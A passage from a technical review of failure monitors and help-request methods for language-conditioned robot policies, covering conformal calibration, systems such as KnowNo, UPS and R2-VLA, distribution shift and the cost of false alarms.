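| D. Open the drawer | 0.04 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 |

The *prediction set* contains every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold. To find the threshold, the designer collects past scenarios, marks the right option in each, and scores each scenario as 1 minus the probability of that option. The designer then ranks the scores, as for an alarm threshold. With 39 scenarios and an allowed error of 15%, the designer takes the 34th-smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25, which here means A and B.

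If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If the owner had said "the plastic bowl", option A might have had a probability of 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking. If the person sees that the right option is missing, they stop the robot. The robot therefore chooses the wrong step without asking only when the one remaining option is wrong.

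For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by its least probable correct step, so one threshold covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios per calibration set and tightened the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% confidence for the particular set they drew.

KnowNo was tested on three real robot set-ups. The first was an arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the plan was right in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed the task in 38%. The second was a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target was 85%. The plan was right in 87% of trials, and the robot completed the task in 76% and asked for help in 67%. The third was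 a two-armed robot that was given only ambiguous instructions. In ten trials, it asked for help nine times and succeeded nine times.

These help rates are high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, the robot had about the same planning success but asked for help even more often, at 72% of steps in the sorting task and in 81% of the kitchen trials.

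### A confident plan and the wrong motion

KnowNo's guarantee depends on four assumptions. New tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. The right step must be among the options, or the model must give enough probability to option E. This requires the text to describe every relevant object, since the planner can't suggest fetching a cup that the object detector missed. The person must answer correctly. Finally, the controller must carry out the chosen step as written.

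A policy acting on a proxy violates the last assumption. Suppose the owner asks for the cup, and the planner gives "pick up the cup" a probability of 0.97. The prediction set contains only that option, so the robot doesn't ask. The policy receives the right instruction but lifts the bowl. If there had been two cups, the robot might have asked which one, received a correct answer and still lifted the bowl.

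In a single-step task, KnowNo would ask exactly the same questions if someone replaced the policy with one that always lifted the bowl, because the decision to ask doesn't depend on the policy. In a longer task, the planner gets a new description after each step and might detect the bowl in the gripper. But the calibration sequences assume that every earlier step was correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the planner does after an incorrect step.

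When the kitchen robot could ask for help, it had the right plan in 87% of trials but succeeded in only 76%, missing its 85% target. About one correct plan in eight failed in execution. Without help, it had the right plan in 62% of trials and succeeded in 51%, so the gap was 11 points in both cases. Asking improved the plans but did not visibly narrow the gap. Ren and colleagues don't report how many of the execution failures involved the wrong object.

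Kwok and colleagues call the mismatch between an instruction and the resulting action the "intention-action gap". Giving the policy a clearer instruction may not close it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the late layers of several policies with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of those policies, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly needs the instruction to do LIBERO's object tasks.

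However, asking can catch a proxy in the planner. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the planner, it favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B, though the letters had nothing to do with the task. Calibration compensated by making the prediction sets larger. In a test without the robot, plan success stayed at 87%, but the planner asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

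Some later systems still ask only about the instruction. In *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), a vision-language model detects ambiguous requests and resolves them in conversation, and then a separate diffusion model moves the arm. This should help when someone asks for the bowl and there are two, but the system has no reason to ask when someone clearly requests the only cup.

### Asking about what the arm would do

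A request for help can depend on the policy if the options describe the policy's own likely actions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) takes this approach with a system called UPS (uncertainty-aware policy steering). Before each phase of a task, UPS samples ten action sequences from the policy. A *world model*, a network that predicts how the scene will change, turns each sequence into predicted images. A vision-language model then describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". UPS merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".

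Another vision-language model then estimates how likely each option is to match the owner's request, and conformal calibration selects which options to keep in the prediction set. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control of the arm.

UPS could catch the owner's bowl problem before the arm moves. If all ten samples lift the bowl, there are only two options, "the robot lifts the bowl" and "none of the above". For the request "pick up the cup", "none of the above" should get nearly all the probability, so the robot should ask a person to take over. But the entropy of the ten samples would be 0, so a monitor that relied on their spread would let the robot continue.

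The judge has to be willing to reject every sample, which Yuan and colleagues found difficult. In one example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand", and all ten samples use the right-hand hole. A vision-language model asked directly tends to choose that hole, ignoring the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS therefore has the model list the user's possible intentions θ first and combine them:

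P(y | samples, ℓ) = Σ_θ P(y | samples, θ) · P(θ | ℓ)

where y is an option and ℓ the instruction. Suppose the model thinks the user is right-handed with probability 0.6, and that each intention determines the answer completely. The right-hand hole then gets 0.6 and "none of the above" gets 0.4. If both pass the threshold, the robot asks. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and a person has to take over.

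Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins. The policy received camera images but no instruction, so the only way to make it follow a request was to choose among its samples. On 20 ambiguous requests, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials, FOREWARN (which chooses among samples without calibration) in 50%, and UPS in 65%. FOREWARN carried out an action that failed in eight trials, and UPS did so in two. In UPS's remaining five trials, it correctly asked a person to take over.

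The test was easier than the owner's kitchen in one respect, because the policy's 100 demonstrations covered both bins and ten samples would often include the requested one. If a policy lifted the bowl 95% of the time, all ten samples would go to the bowl about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the robot would have to hand over control much more often. The trials also had only one cup to pick up, so they tested for a wrong destination but not a wrong object.

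UPS's guarantee assumes that the predicted images match what will happen and that the descriptions are correct. In the kitchen, the world model would have to predict a motion toward the bowl, and the model that writes the descriptions would have to describe it as one. If either model replaced the bowl with the cup, the judge would approve the wrong action.

### Requests based on the next action

Two other systems check the next planned action for signs of trouble, without predicting the outcome of the task. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) triggers requests for help based on π0-FAST's action tokens. For each token, the monitor computes the entropy, the negative log probability and two other measures of uncertainty. A small network takes the whole series as input and estimates whether the robot needs help.

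Karli and colleagues argue that the pattern of uncertainty across tokens matters more than any single level. Simple summaries of uncertainty can perform poorly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested the average and maximum uncertainty over tokens with OpenVLA and found balanced accuracies of only 0.49 to 0.53. When Karli and colleagues trained their network on labels for individual steps, it asked for help at 47% of steps in failed rollouts and 5% in successful ones. When they trained it only on whether each rollout succeeded, it asked at 10.5% and 0.8% of steps. They scored the requests against human labels, so these figures don't measure whether help would have made the failed rollouts succeed.

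A person labeled the steps by marking any action that didn't contribute to the task, which should include reaching for the wrong object. But the monitor's only input is the policy's uncertainty about its tokens, which may be nearly the same whether the owner asks for the bowl or the cup.

In Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the trigger is a prediction of how wrong the action is. Their system, R2-VLA, uses a policy that looks up similar demonstrations while it runs. A small network reads the policy's activations and estimates how far the planned action is from the one an expert would take. For a chunk of H actions with D dimensions each, the training target is

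u = √[ (1/HD) Σ_h Σ_d ((â_{h,d} − a^E_{h,d}) / σ_d)² ]

where â is the policy's action, a^E is the expert's, and σ_d is the usual spread of dimension d. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the next action.

This target could catch a proxy that the policy pursues confidently, which entropy can't. If the expert would reach for the cup and the policy is about to reach for the bowl, u is large even when the policy is confident. Liu and colleagues also trained the network with deliberately bad demonstrations in the policy's context, including visually similar scenes with a different goal. But the network still has to detect the error from the policy's activations. If the training data contains no expert actions for fetching the cup in that kitchen, the network has no direct example of what the policy should have done.

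R2-VLA's calibration includes the robot's execution, which KnowNo's leaves out. Liu and colleagues ran the complete system on separate tasks with each candidate threshold, kept the thresholds that passed a statistical test of the task-failure rate, and chose the one with the fewest requests for help. The system met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and LIBERO suite. With π0-FAST, requests raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the expert supplied 49% of the actions. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%. A trigger based on action entropy reached 70.2%, with requests at 59% of decisions.

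The "expert" in these tests was another trained policy. It supplied only the next action when asked, never an answer about the goal, and then the original policy decided again. This may be a poor remedy for a persistent proxy, because a policy that tends to move toward the bowl could turn back toward it as soon as it regained control. On LIBERO's long tasks, the expert supplied 66% of π0-FAST's actions, yet the robot succeeded in only 43% of rollouts.

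The table compares the systems. For success without requests, it reports the results of KnowNo's planner acting alone, of FOREWARN for comparison with UPS, and of the original policy for comparison with R2-VLA. The UPS figures combine results from 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

| System and test | What triggers a request | How often | Success without requests | Success with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
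| KnowNo, sorting food | The planner finds several steps plausible | 58% of planned steps | 38% | 74% |
| KnowNo, office kitchen | The planner finds several steps plausible | 67% of trials | 51% | 76% |
| UPS, cup into a bin | Several predicted outcomes may fit the request, or none does | 6% of control steps | 65% | 75% |
| INSIGHT, toy kitchen | A pattern of uncertainty across action tokens | 5% of steps in successes, 47% in failures | not tested | not tested |
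| R2-VLA with π0-FAST, LIBERO | The predicted distance from an expert's action | 49% of decisions | 62.8% | 72.0% |

The frequencies aren't directly comparable. A planned step in KnowNo can be a complete pick-and-place movement, while UPS counts moments of control, with a whole question as one moment. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because R2-VLA's includes actions supplied by the expert, while UPS's excludes trials in which the robot asked a person to take over. On the same cup task, people intervened in 10% of control steps when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to step in, and in 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the interventions.

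None of these results measures how often a monitor detects a robot doing the wrong task. UPS has the most suitable trigger, because it compares the outcome of the policy's motion with the request, but its trials didn't include a policy with a strong habit.

### What should the robot ask?

When there are two cups, it is useful for the robot to ask "Which cup do you want?", but the answer doesn't show where the arm will go. Asking "I am about to lift the bowl. Is that right?" can expose the proxy, provided that the robot's statement describes its planned motion. If the robot only repeats the instruction or the planner's chosen step, it will say "I am about to lift the cup", the owner will agree, and the arm will lift the bowl.

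The owner therefore has to compare the statement with what they want, and the system has to compare it with what the arm would do. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a way to make the second comparison for policies that write out their plans in words. The method samples several action sequences, simulates their outcomes and uses a vision-language model to score how well each outcome matches the written plan. It can reject a motion toward the bowl when the plan names the cup, and an owner who reads the plan can object if it names the bowl.

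The robot must also carry out the motion it described. Suppose a policy goes for the cup in 30% of its samples. The robot describes one of these, and the owner approves. If the policy then samples a new plan, there is a 70% chance that it leads somewhere else. UPS avoids this by carrying out the selected sequence until its next check. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the robot should make a new prediction before it continues.

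The options the robot offers also matter. When several actions are acceptable, KnowNo's calibration is designed to include at least one of them, while UPS's is designed to include them all, so that the user can choose instead of accepting the robot's guess. To catch a proxy, the question must also let the user reject every option. An owner who wants the cup can't get it by choosing between "lift the bowl by the rim" and "lift the bowl from below".

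A robot that asks only when it is uncertain won't ask when it is confidently doing the wrong thing. To catch those cases, it would have to state its intended action before every task, which would interrupt people often, or ask whenever the predicted outcome doesn't match the request.

The owner's objection may not be enough to correct the robot. "No, I meant the cup" gives the policy much the same instruction it just failed to follow. In UPS, the owner's answer changes which sample the robot selects, so it can help if at least one sample goes to the cup. Otherwise, the owner has to guide the arm or fetch the cup themselves.

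## Do the monitors stay calibrated when conditions change?

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only while new successful rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration ones. Suppose the designer calibrated the kitchen robot's monitor in a tidy kitchen in daylight. The owner then buys new cups, leaves shopping on the counter, switches on a lamp and says "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the cup". Each change alters the policy's inputs, which can change its activations, planned actions and any score computed from them. A software update to the policy can also change the scores, even if the kitchen and the request stay the same.

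### The same threshold, different scores

Suppose a monitor's highest score in each rollout follows one of two bell curves, centred on 0.30 for successful rollouts and 0.55 for failed ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.464 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. A change in conditions then moves all the scores up or down by 0.10.

| Change in scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
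|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All rise by 0.10 | 26% | 97% | 0.96 |
| All fall by 0.10 | 0.4% | 44% | 0.96 |

Clutter might raise the scores by making the scene look unfamiliar. If a monitor measures the spread of the policy's sampled plans, an update that makes those plans more alike would lower its scores. The owner will notice when scores rise, because the robot keeps stopping for no reason. When scores fall, the monitor misses more than half of the failures, but the owner sees only fewer alarms. The AUROC depends only on how the rollouts rank, so it stays the same in both cases.

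Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found large gaps in simulation between how well monitors ranked rollouts and how well their thresholds worked. Their monitor, PFD, makes four copies of the policy with small random changes to the weights. It runs the original and the copies from the same starting noise and measures how much their planned actions differ. For PFD and four other monitors, they set a 5% threshold using 50 successful rollouts from each LIBERO suite. They kept those thresholds for 6,000 rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, in which the objects' positions, the objects' appearance or the surroundings had changed.

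PFD had the best averages, with an AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 0.760. On the object tasks with altered objects, FIPER's entropy score had an AUROC of 0.848 but a balanced accuracy of 0.537, barely above chance. If the best possible threshold has a balanced accuracy of b, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − 2(1 − b)², so an AUROC of 0.848 means that some threshold would have reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.72. The score still separated many failures from successes, but the old threshold was in the wrong place. Only 32 of those 500 rollouts failed, so the figures are rough.

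On the object tasks with moved objects, the ranking failed too. The entropy score had an AUROC of 0.428, the spread of sampled plans 0.484 and PFD 0.640. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the same kind of change led π0.5 to reach for a named object's old place, so the sampled plans here may have agreed on the wrong place. PFD did much better on the spatial tasks with moved objects, where its AUROC was 0.961. In one of those rollouts, it raised an alarm before the robot put the bowl where the plate used to be.

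### When the policy changes

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the effect of each planned action chunk, and a second network turns the series of predictions into a failure score. The threshold for that score varies over time, but the method fixes the whole curve in advance using held-out successes. The threshold therefore doesn't adapt to new conditions after deployment, although the paper calls the calibration adaptive.

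Lee and Har chose a constant threshold over a time-varying one because changed conditions can make the robot faster or slower. A time-varying threshold might compare a slower robot's grasp with the part of past rollouts in which the robot was already carrying the object.

Foresight doesn't need the policy's activations, so its designers could train it on one policy's rollouts and test it on another's. The table shows their results on a real robot arm.

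| Trained on rollouts from | Tested on rollouts from | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that π0.5's ability to recover explains the poor result in the last row. If π0.5 misses the toy lion it should pick up first, it may take the banana and then go back for the lion. ACT tends to fail after such a miss, so a monitor trained on ACT may treat the miss as a sign of failure. An update that teaches a robot to correct its mistakes could therefore cause more false alarms.

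These results don't show whether a 5% target still gives 5% false alarms after the policy changes, because the researchers chose the target with the best balanced accuracy. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires calibration to match deployment.

Recalibrating takes little computation. Podolinsky and colleagues retrained their monitor in 6.8 seconds and recalibrated it in under 2 milliseconds. Collecting enough rollouts with known outcomes after each change is harder.

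### Adding changed scenes to the calibration set

To anticipate changes in conditions, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, add "contrast sets" to the training and calibration data of a *SAFE* probe, which predicts failure from the policy's activations. A contrast set contains new rollouts of a known task with distracting objects in the scene, a reworded instruction, or both. In simulation, they used ChatGPT to write three paraphrases of each instruction. They reran the unchanged policy each time, since it might act differently, and labelled each new rollout as a success or failure.

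The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, a collection of altered LIBERO tasks. The real-robot tests used a Franka arm and included clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. The next table gives F1 scores, with the paper's AUC values in brackets.

| Monitor | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 (0) | 0.83 (0) | 0.73 (0) | 0.77 (0) |
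| SAFE | 0.71 (0.33) | 0.86 (0.59) | 0.41 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.55) |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.75 (0.43) | 0.87 (0.65) | 0.58 (0.26) | 0.81 (0.66) |
| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 (0.44) | 0.86 (0.68) | 0.45 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 (0.45) | 0.87 (0.80) | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.81 (0.67) |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every column, but its F1 for π0 on the real arm is well below the 0.73 that a monitor gets by always predicting failure. Such a monitor catches every failure, and the share of its alarms that are real equals the share of rollouts that fail, p. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those two shares, is therefore

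2p/(1 + p)

The always-alarm monitor's F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed. SAFECAST's lower F1 shows that it missed many failures, but it may still be more useful than a constant alarm, which can't distinguish failures from successes. With a 10% false-alarm target, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.30 and SAFE's was 0.17. If at least half of the alarms were real, SAFECAST caught only about a fifth of the failures and SAFE about a tenth.

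These F1 values are also averages over nine false-alarm targets, from 10% to 90%. Much of each average therefore comes from settings that few owners would accept, such as one that could let the monitor interrupt 90% of successful rollouts.

### Why the AUC values can fall below 0.5

In SAFECAST's results, the AUC covers only the part of the curve between the strictest and loosest thresholds tested, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean, as it normally would, that a monitor ranks rollouts worse than chance. If those thresholds gave false-alarm rates from 10% to 60%, a perfect monitor would have an area of 0.5 and a random one 0.175. A monitor that always predicts failure gives a single point, so its area is 0.

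The simulated results for π0 show how misleading this can be. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly every version of the probe caught all of these failures at every threshold. With every failure caught, the F1 scores and the numbers of successes and failures determine the false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm target | SAFE's actual rate | SAFECAST's actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
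| 10% | 26.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 59.4% | 57.8% |

When a monitor catches every failure, the area between the 10% and 90% targets equals the difference between its false-alarm rates at those targets. That difference is 0.33 for SAFE and 0.45 for SAFECAST, which matches the reported AUC values. Over the full range, the areas would be at least 0.85 for SAFE and 0.93 for SAFECAST.

The monitors did not stay calibrated in this setting. SAFE's false-alarm rate was about four times its 5% target, and adding contrast sets cut the excess by roughly two thirds. Both monitors had perfect detection, but this may be partly because failed LIBERO rollouts are longer than successful ones.

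### What wider calibration costs

In the bell-curve example, suppose half of the successful runs used for calibration come from the tidy kitchen and half from a cluttered one, where all scores are 0.10 higher. The threshold that gives 5% false alarms overall rises from 0.464 to about 0.534. The false-alarm rate is then about 9% in the cluttered kitchen and 1% in the tidy one, where detection falls from 80% to 56%.

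OpenVLA's simulated results show a similar drawback. With a 2% target, adding contrast sets to both training and calibration lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.77, though it raised F1 at targets of 5% and above.

More varied calibration data did not reliably help. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried new lighting, new table surfaces and other sentence structures, but pooling these changes generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and simple rewordings. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. That would require calibration data with the same mix of conditions as the owner's kitchen, which the designer doesn't know.

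### Tasks that are new to the monitor

Podolinsky and colleagues tested their calibration methods on tasks left out of the monitor's training and calibration. Max-conformal and functional conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs. Learn-then-Test met it in 40% to 86% of the runs in which it returned a threshold, depending on the target.

This comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the runs in which the method returned no threshold. Its thresholds were probably also more cautious to begin with, since all of them had met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks.

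The scores also became worse at separating failures from successes, which a new threshold can't fix. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures each monitor caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Flagging rollouts at random from the start would catch 20%. When they held out a whole skill, such as stacking, their own monitor fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on new ones, and a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 71.2% to 15.9%.

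### Correcting the threshold

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a way to adjust the threshold after deployment and describes two earlier methods.

*Weighted conformal prediction*, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Each case's weight is its density ratio, which is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose 80% of the calibration successes were in daylight and 20% by lamplight, but successes are now split evenly between the two. Each daylight rollout gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each lamplight rollout gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The designer then sets the threshold using the weighted ranking.

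The designer has to know this ratio or estimate it very accurately, which is easy for lamplight but hard for everything a camera might show. Reweighting cannot help if no calibration rollout took place by lamplight. The method also assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same distribution of outcomes, but a policy update can change that distribution.

Cauchois and colleagues instead choose a cautious threshold that works for any shift up to a given size. One simple measure of size is the *total variation distance*, d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For the scores of successful rollouts, this implies

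new false-alarm rate ≤ α + d

In the bell-curve example, d is 0.38, so a 5% target guarantees only that the rate stays below 43%. The actual rate after the upward shift was 26%. Such a bound requires a trustworthy limit on d, and the designer can't get one from calibration data alone.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, the method of Gibbs and Candès, doesn't need to know the shift in advance. It changes the working false-alarm target αₜ after each case:

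αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

For a monitor, each case would be a successful rollout, and errₜ would be 1 if the rollout set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the working target changes. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers the target by 0.00475, and a successful rollout without one raises it by 0.00025. The monitor therefore becomes less sensitive after false alarms and slowly more sensitive when there are none.

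However the conditions change, the average error over T cases differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

With these settings and α₁ = 0.05, the limit is 191/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 successful rollouts. At 20 successful rollouts a day, that takes more than two and a half years. A larger γ reduces the number of rollouts needed but makes the threshold less stable.

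The method can also reduce false alarms by switching the monitor off. With 39 calibration scores, the threshold becomes infinite if αₜ falls below 0.025. Six false alarms in a row are enough to cause this, and the monitor then detects nothing until after 14 successes. The long-run guarantee still holds, because it doesn't cover missed failures.

The more basic obstacle is getting feedback. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where the true value becomes available each day. With a robot, someone has to judge whether each rollout succeeded, and if an alarm stops the robot, nobody can observe whether it would have finished the task correctly.

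Later versions relax other requirements. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a short-term accuracy bound without assuming that the size of the shift is known. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports faster recovery after sudden changes in synthetic data. Both still learn from observed outcomes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the original rule to safety analysis with world models, and it too updates the rule only after observing the true output. A robot can predict its next camera image and check the prediction moments later, but this doesn't show whether it fetched the right object.

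### New wording is not a new task

The studies hardly test commands that change the right motion while the scene stays the same, and vision shortcuts cause failures in this situation. For example, the owner might ask for the cup in a kitchen where the robot has always lifted the bowl. Rewording a command, such as saying "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the cup", doesn't change the right motion.

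| Study | What changed | Did the requested task change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Har | Object positions, appearance or surroundings | No |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | The policy | No |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, simulation | Scene or wording | No |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, real arm | Scene, wording, objects and some tasks | Sometimes, but the results are pooled |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Tasks held out from the monitor | Yes, but not specifically in familiar scenes |

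Rajaprakash and colleagues also reversed the goal by telling the robot to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. π0's success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, and they suggest that it sometimes ignored the negation and did the familiar task. This comes close to testing for a proxy, but they used these rollouts to train and calibrate the monitor and tested it on LIBERO-Plus instead. They therefore did not measure how often the monitor detects a robot doing the forbidden task.

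When the task is new but the scene is familiar, calibration can fail so that the monitor stops correct rollouts more often than wrong ones. Suppose the robot usually lifts the bowl when asked for the cup, and its scores are centred on 0.30, like those of its successes on familiar tasks. In the rare rollouts where it fetches the cup, the unfamiliar motion raises the scores to around 0.40. With the original threshold, the monitor would stop 5% of the wrong rollouts and 26% of the correct ones.

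The designer could recalibrate using successful cup rollouts, but collecting the 19 needed for a 5% false-alarm target would take about 144 attempts at π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO-CF. The new threshold, around 0.564, would reduce false alarms on correct cup rollouts to 5%, but the monitor would then stop only 0.4% of the rollouts in which the robot took the bowl.

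## What do false alarms cost, and when is an alarm worth raising?

Even when a monitor stays within its stated false-alarm rate, most of its alarms may be false. The rate is the share of good rollouts that trigger an alarm, and a robot that works well has many more good rollouts than bad ones.

### How many alarms are right?

Let p be the share of rollouts that are bad (the *base rate*), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right, called the *precision*, is

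precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the kitchen robot does 200 tasks a day, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Base rate | Bad rollouts per day | Caught | Missed | False stops | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 15% |

If a better policy lowers the base rate from 5% to 1%, the owner still gets about ten false stops a day, but only about two real ones. For half the alarms to be right at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. A conformal threshold for that target needs at least 109 successful rollouts, compared with 19 for a 5% target.

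The base rate also depends on the request. On LIBERO-CF, where the instructions conflict with what the policy usually does, π0.5 failed in 87% of rollouts. If the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates there, 99% of its alarms would be correct, but the request alone would be a good reason to stop.

A low false-alarm rate can also produce many alarms when a monitor makes many checks. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hidden hazards while a vehicle is moving. With false-alarm limits of 1%, 2% and 5% for each short window of sound, it raised 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so these hourly rates are based on about 6, 11 and 27 alarms.

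### Weighing a false stop against a miss

Let q be the probability that the current rollout is bad, given what the monitor has observed. Stopping a good rollout costs C_f, and letting a bad one continue costs C_m. The expected cost is (1 − q)C_f for stopping and qC_m for continuing, so stopping is cheaper when

q > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The figures below are invented and measure the owner's time. Answering a call from the robot takes two minutes, and an automatic retry wastes ten seconds. A toy in the wrong box takes 30 seconds to move, and a hot pan in the wrong place does damage that the owner considers as bad as losing three hours.

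| Task and response | C_f | C_m | Respond if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toys, call the owner | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Sorting toys, retry automatically | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Moving a hot pan, call the owner | 120 | 10,800 | 1.1% |

At a 5% base rate, where 49% of alarms are correct, an alarm about a toy justifies retrying but not calling the owner. At a 1% base rate, it justifies neither. An alarm about the pan justifies calling the owner at both base rates.

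For the pan, a 5% base rate of bad rollouts is already above the 1.1% threshold, so without a monitor the owner should supervise every pan task. If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability of a bad rollout falls to about 0.6%, which is below the threshold, and the robot can work alone.

The rule assumes that a response prevents the full cost of a miss. If it prevents only a fraction r, rC_m replaces C_m in the rule. A policy that took the wrong toy because of a learned habit will probably take it again, so a retry may do little good. If only one retry in ten works, the threshold for retrying rises from 25% to 77%.

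### Turning a score into a probability

To use this rule, the designer needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the rollouts the monitor rates as 80% likely to be bad should be bad. A cosine similarity, an entropy or a running total is not a calibrated probability, even if it ranks rollouts well. *Isotonic regression* can convert scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that never decreases to the observed frequency of bad cases. *Evidence of Absence* uses this method for its hazard scores. The method requires recorded failures as well as successes, and the resulting probabilities depend on the base rate in those records.

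In the earlier bell-curve example, scores centred on 0.30 for successful rollouts and 0.55 for failed ones. A rollout that scores 0.50 has a 26% chance of failure if 5% of all rollouts fail, but only a 6% chance if 1% do.

A bound on false alarms isn't enough to set the threshold, because it doesn't account for the base rate or how bad each kind of error is. The thresholds below minimize expected loss for the same bell curves and a 5% base rate.

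| Task and response | Score threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toys, call the owner | 0.60 | 0.1% | 31% |
| Sorting toys, retry automatically | 0.50 | 2.3% | 70% |
| Moving a hot pan, call the owner | 0.36 | 27% | 97% |

A threshold set for exactly 5% false alarms would be too sensitive for the toys and not sensitive enough for the pan.

### When acting on alarms costs more than it saves

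Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether responding to alarms is worthwhile. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy at regular points in 1,562 rollouts, then restarted from those points over 128,000 times, either letting the policy continue or first running a short recovery script. They also calculated what would happen if each alarm stopped the attempt and reset the scene for another try.

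They measure costs in resets and count the running time of a typical successful rollout as 0.1 resets. Let S be the running time saved by stopping a detected failure early, and F the cost of an unnecessary reset and the new attempt that follows. Acting on alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · S / F

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of rollouts on altered LIBERO tasks. A simple monitor that measured how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks caught 88% of these failures. It caught them at step 133 of 220 on average, so each catch saved only about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate, f*, was therefore 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Under the decision rule, about 93% of alarms would have to be right for them to be worth acting on, and only about 66% were.

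Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and when the false alarms occurred. In the two main tests, no real monitor was shown to reduce costs compared with never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight set-ups raised no alarms on new rollouts. Alarms were worthwhile more often with deliberately weakened policies. A monitor modelled on SAFE reduced costs in three of six tests with these policies, with the largest reduction where 34% of rollouts failed.

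These results apply better to tasks with toys than to tasks with pans. All 262 recorded failures ran to the time limit, and the model includes only the time lost and the reset that follows. It doesn't account for a burned counter or a stove left on, so it would undervalue an alarm that prevented either.

Responding to alarms by running the recovery script instead of resetting made the extra cost of acting on them 3 to 13 times smaller, but the main tests still didn't show a saving.

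### Early alarms and late ones

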